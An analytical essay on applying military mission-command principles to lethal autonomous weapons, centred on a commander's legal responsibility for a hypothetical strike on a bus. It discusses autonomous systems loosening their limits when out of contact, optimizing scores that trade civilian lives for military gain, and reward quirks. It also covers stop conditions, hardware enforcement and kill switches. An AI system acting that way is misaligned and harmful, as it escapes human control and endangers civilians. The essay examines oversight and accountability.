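In May 2020, two American papers on mission command and armed robots appeared within eight days and reached opposite conclusions. In one, Robert Bunker, a security scholar who taught at the Army War College, argued that mission command is "solely meant" for command between humans, according to the abstract in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*. AUSA, the Army association that published his paper, says he also wanted a full review of how such machines would operate under the doctrine.

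In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), then an Air Force major, called the same principles a wise approach to using these weapons because they keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. Michael and Bunker disagree less than they seem to, because Bunker asked whether a machine can meet the principles, while Michael asked whether they can guide the officer who uses it. When a weapon cannot meet a principle, the officer using it may need that principle even more.

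Hepworth and colleagues returned to Bunker's question in April 2026. The cautious verdicts in their first table are Bunker's, and they replace most of these verdicts with their own in the second. The reasons in the middle column come from Viher's (2020) review of Bunker's paper.

| Principle | Does it apply to machines? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
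| Shared understanding | In part: logical understanding, but not moral | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | In part: only for well-defined problems | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part, for the same reason | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part, for the same reason | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |

Part of Bunker's argument is out of date. In Viher's summary, Bunker argued that machines had so far beaten people only in clearly defined settings such as chess, go and poker, and made worse decisions than people as situations became more complex. AI agents now handle work that is much less clearly defined. His point that machines lack moral understanding does not depend on how skilled they are, and it matters more for the passengers.

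### The principles at the bridge

Both assessments reject mutual trust, because the machine cannot trust its commander in return. Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander base his confidence in the machine on its tested reliability. But confidence can also be misplaced. They imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because a quirk of its reward function favors familiar data. The soldiers treat it like a dog with a favorite human. Michael cites a survey in which American specialists who direct air strikes considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Familiarity may increase trust whether or not the machine is reliable, so a commander should rely on results from tests under the conditions he expects.

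Hepworth and colleagues credit machines with too much *shared understanding*. They say that a machine can build a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent, but when they discuss future research, they concede that a machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". A commander can tell a court that the weapon held its fire in 299 runs, but not that he relied on something nobody can measure.

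The commander gives the fictional vehicle his intent largely as numbers. He wants to get the wounded soldier to surgery and keep his own unit hidden, and he chooses one of three routes that the vehicle offers. He then tells the vehicle to report if its risk of detection rises above normal levels, and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the journey. The software has to interpret any instructions he leaves in general words, and he also has to test how it interprets them.

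The Pentagon's prize for software that takes orders in plain language makes such testing more urgent. General Donovan's list of what people should tell the machines leaves out the purpose, which the U.S. Army puts first when its officers write orders for people. An Army program described by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command also aims to bring robots into a cycle of intent, trust and understanding, so that soldiers can spend less attention operating them. Easier tasking helps a tired officer at night. But if he says "let nothing across" and the software converts this into settings, he approves those settings when he confirms the order, so he should see them first.

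Hepworth and colleagues consider *mission orders* well suited to machines because they give the end state and limits without prescribing a method. Their form does suit machines, but an order to an optimizing weapon has to be longer than one to a lieutenant, who can fill in much of what the order leaves out.

The most debatable moment in Hepworth and colleagues' story involves *initiative*. A fallen tree blocks an ambulance's route, and the only workable detour adds 7 percent to the journey. The ambulance tries to notify the commander, fails to reach him, and takes the detour anyway. He approves it when the message arrives. They regard this as mission command, and for an ambulance they are probably right. But a weapon designed the same way would loosen its limits whenever nobody could stop it, and a later message could not reverse a strike. If the commander knew before launch that the weapon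 would relax a limit when it lost contact, he could not rely on that limit in his defence.

Both assessments find *risk acceptance* easy for a machine because it can calculate risks, but calculating a risk is different from accepting it, and only a person can be held responsible for accepting it. Suppose the console asks the commander to choose the highest acceptable chance of striking a civilian vehicle, and he enters 2 percent. The weapon can use that figure as a limit, and a German prosecutor has written evidence that he recognised the possibility of such a strike and accepted it. The figure would still be far too low for a conviction at the ICC.

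### Deciding in advance

The commander may have no time to make these judgments once the weapon is operating. Devitt (2023), in an earlier work also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write an advance *control* directive while they still have time to deliberate, authorising an autonomous system's future actions. The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, in which a person sets out which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

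The commander would prepare by working with the system in development, simulation, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down simulations of very fast systems so that a person could follow each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as undersea surveillance vehicles, so that long uneventful stretches did not dull the observer's attention. For swarms, they would run many tests at high speed and show people the range of results.

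This partly answers Davidovic's objection that nobody can supervise some AI agents in real time, because it moves the human judgment earlier. The medical comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a patient decides what others may do to him, whereas the passengers on the bus have agreed to nothing. A doctor at the bedside can also see that a directive does not fit the case, but the weapon at the bridge would apply its directive whether or not it fit.

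Devitt's method leaves the particular legal limits to each directive, so a directive's effect in court would depend on what the commander wrote. A directive authorising the weapon to destroy any vehicle that could block the road would support the argument that he had approved an attack on a bus under certain conditions. One prohibiting attacks on anything but enemy military vehicles would be good evidence that he had neither wanted nor accepted such an attack.

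### What current rules require

Officers will soon need such guidance more often. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new American command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months before the memo.

The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael complained that an earlier version did not define this phrase, and thought its meaning became even less clear once an enemy disrupted communications. The officer at the bridge gets more help from another provision, under which a weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.

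*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The dispute makes little difference for the weapon at the bridge, because the directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, as this one can.

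A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of November, Blycha, Myint and colleagues had found no public evidence of an update (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A commander should therefore check which version applies before relying on the 2023 text.

Australia's defence policy, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, requires each function that uses AI to have an identifiable Accountable Officer, who answers for its actions, decisions and outcomes. Nobody can transfer that accountability to a technology. Officers must document every delegation and every transfer of accountability, and be able to trace how the system's inputs led to its outputs. The Accountable Officer chooses how closely people control the system.

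Naming the responsible officer in the document helps with the problem of many hands, because an investigator knows whom to question first. If the commander hands over to another officer at midnight, the document also shows who was responsible when the bus came at 02:00. But a court should not treat an officer's name on the form as evidence that he knew or intended anything.

In 2019, the states taking part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons affirmed the general principles that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons and that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. Hepworth and colleagues report that by 2025 the expert group that conducts the talks had moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted more, and Devitt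 quotes its calls for effective supervision, timely intervention and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The directive, the Australian policy and the 2019 principles do not create a war crime. But to prove dereliction of duty in a military court, a prosecutor must first show what the officer's duties were, and binding national rules can establish them.

### Limits for the bridge order

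Under its original settings, the weapon was to minimize crossings and leave the bridge standing. After hearing about the bus, the commander does better to permit attacks only on vehicles the weapon has identified as enemy military vehicles than to add a ban on attacking buses. A ban on buses would leave ambulances, tractors and everything else he had not thought of unprotected. If he lists the permitted targets instead, the weapon may not attack any vehicle it cannot identify, including kinds that nobody anticipated.

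This limit can let more enemy vehicles cross. In the earlier example, an average of two would cross if the weapon spared the bus and one if it did not. If such a choice arises on 20 nights in 100, the limit lets 0.2 more vehicles cross a night on average. The commander should know this figure so that he can post men with anti-tank weapons on the near bank. He may not drop the limit to prevent the extra crossings.

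A penalty for civilian deaths is not an adequate substitute. Suppose the score adds 1/20 of a crossing for each civilian killed. That protects a bus with forty passengers, but the weapon would destroy one with ten, because doing so scores 1 + 10/20 = 1.5, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 2 for sparing it. The weapon will kill civilians whenever the military gain exceeds the penalty. The number would also prove that the commander had thought about civilians and had still allowed deliberate attacks on them.

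The list of targets does not protect people near a lawful target. If an enemy truck drives close behind a bus, the weapon could attack the truck and kill the bus passengers. The settings should make the weapon hold its fire when it detects civilians within the danger area, unless a person approves the shot. That person can judge whether the expected harm would be excessive and can be held responsible for the judgment.

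The commander also limits the weapon to the road and the approaches to the bridge, and to the hours before 0600. He states the purpose too, so that the sergeant at the console can use it even if the weapon cannot. If the battalion gives up its position at midnight, somebody has to know that there is no longer a reason to fire.

These limits are the commander's best evidence that he neither wanted nor accepted an attack on a bus. They are much weaker evidence if he knows that the software often mistakes buses for troop carriers in the dark, because he is then relying on a limit he has reason to think will fail.

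### Checks before launch

Before he switches the weapon on, the commander needs answers to five questions:

- Is this the weapon that the engineers tested? A software update can change its behavior, and Blycha and colleagues argue that retraining a weapon should also trigger a new legal review.
- Do the settings match the order? He compares the planner's own settings with what he said, preferably with a second officer who did not write them.
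- What did it do in the runs with a bus? He reads the individual failures as well as the summary.
- Who uses the road at night? Local police, drivers and earlier patrols may know that a bus passes at 02:00.
- Can the sergeant stop it? He tries the switch. It should cut off the weapon's ability to fire directly, without passing through the software that plans the attacks.

A commander who skips these checks may still escape conviction at the ICC, because he cannot be virtually certain of something he never learned. Taken alone, that standard gives officers a reason not to run them. But a prosecutor charging negligence or dereliction of duty can use the missing checks against the commander. An army that wants its officers to carry out the checks should make them compulsory, so that skipping them is itself an offence.

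The checks also protect the commander from liability for other people's mistakes. If he has read an honest report of 299 clean runs and surveyed the traffic, and a hidden fault then makes the weapon fire on a bus, he has a strong defence even to negligence. Any remaining case would be against the people who built or tested the weapon.

### When the weapon must stop

The order should state in advance what ends the weapon's authority to fire:

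- 0600, or an earlier message that the battalion no longer needs the bridge;
- a strike on anything other than an enemy military vehicle, or a credible report of one;
- fog, damage or interference that prevents reliable identification;
- a change on the road that the tests did not cover, such as a column of refugees;
- loss of contact with the operator for longer than a set time.

The last condition is the hardest to set. If the weapon stops firing when it loses contact, an enemy can jam the link and drive across, but if it carries on indefinitely, nobody can call off an unlawful attack. To address the second danger, Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which hardware inside the machine enforces a matching rule for each paragraph of the mission plan. In their fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, the hardware blocks any manoeuvre outside the rules, with or without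 a link, and the drone's authority ends at limits that the plan set before launch.

The proposal has not had a field trial, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Its rules would block only what their drafters wrote down. But the principle suits the bridge better than the ambulance story does, because under it losing contact never gives the machine more freedom. The commander could let the weapon continue for ten minutes against armored vehicles on the bridge itself. Then it would stop, and the men with anti-tank weapons would take over. He would have to set the time limit based on the traffic on the road and how long his men need to get ready.

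Stop conditions matter in court because they turn the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack into instructions the sergeant can follow without waking anyone. If the sergeant ignores them and knowingly lets the weapon attack a second bus, the commander may be liable as the sergeant's superior. If the commander overrides a stop condition, he has made a new decision to use the weapon and can no longer say he merely left it running.

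### Records to keep

The commander keeps the order as he gave it, the settings as the weapon received them, and the software version. He also keeps the test reports he read, his questions about them, and a record of any handover to another officer. The weapon should record what it identified, which alternatives it compared, and why one scored best. Without the reason for the score, investigators might not be able to tell whether a strike was selected to block a road or was a mistake. The console should log what appeared on the screen and when, since a prosecutor cannot assume that the commander saw everything the weapon transmitted.

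Blycha and colleagues want records that establish who authorised each engagement, under which instructions and on what data. Such records can be used to convict an officer as well as to clear him. A report of six strikes on civilian vehicles, for example, proves that he knew of the danger. If the records then show that he set a new limit and got a clean set of runs, they also prove that he dealt with it, but if they show that he went straight to launch, they provide most of the case for recklessness.

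Some officers will therefore prefer to write little down. The trial judges in Blaškić's case gave them some reason for this when they treated his efforts to restrain his troops as evidence against him, but the appeal judges rejected that approach. Having no file is also a poor defence where the rules require one. The weapon's manufacturer and the brigade will probably have copies of the test reports, and a court may ask why the commander did not keep his.

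### After a first unwanted strike

At 02:00 the weapon destroys a bus despite all this. The sergeant stops the weapon at once, without waiting to learn the cause, and the platoon covers the bridge. The commander sends medical help as soon as he safely can. If he lets the weapon run while he investigates, then for every further minute he knows of the danger and could end it.

He then secures the records before anyone restarts or updates the software, reports the strike to his superiors, and warns every unit that uses the same settings. His message may be the first specific warning those units receive. If he keeps the matter quiet and another battalion's weapon destroys a bus the next night, that battalion's commander may have a good defence because he had no such warning. A prosecutor would ask whether the first commander had neglected a duty to report.

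Engineers replay the recorded approach with the original settings to find out why the weapon fired. If it misidentified the bus, a tighter list of targets will not help, and the weapon needs better sensors or daylight. If it fired on the bus to block the road, somebody failed to enter the limit or the planner did not apply it. The commander should also refer any suspected human offence, such as a sergeant removing the limit to improve the score, to an authority that can investigate it, because correcting the weapon does not discharge the commander's duty to punish the sergeant.

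The weapon should not return to the bridge until the same approach has been replayed with the corrected settings and the bus is unharmed, and until the weapon has been tested in a new series of runs with other civilian vehicles. The commander approves the new settings in writing and records what has changed. If he restarted the weapon unchanged at 03:00, he would be making a new decision to use a weapon that he knew had just killed a busload of civilians. If another bus came, he could not claim that he had never considered that possibility.
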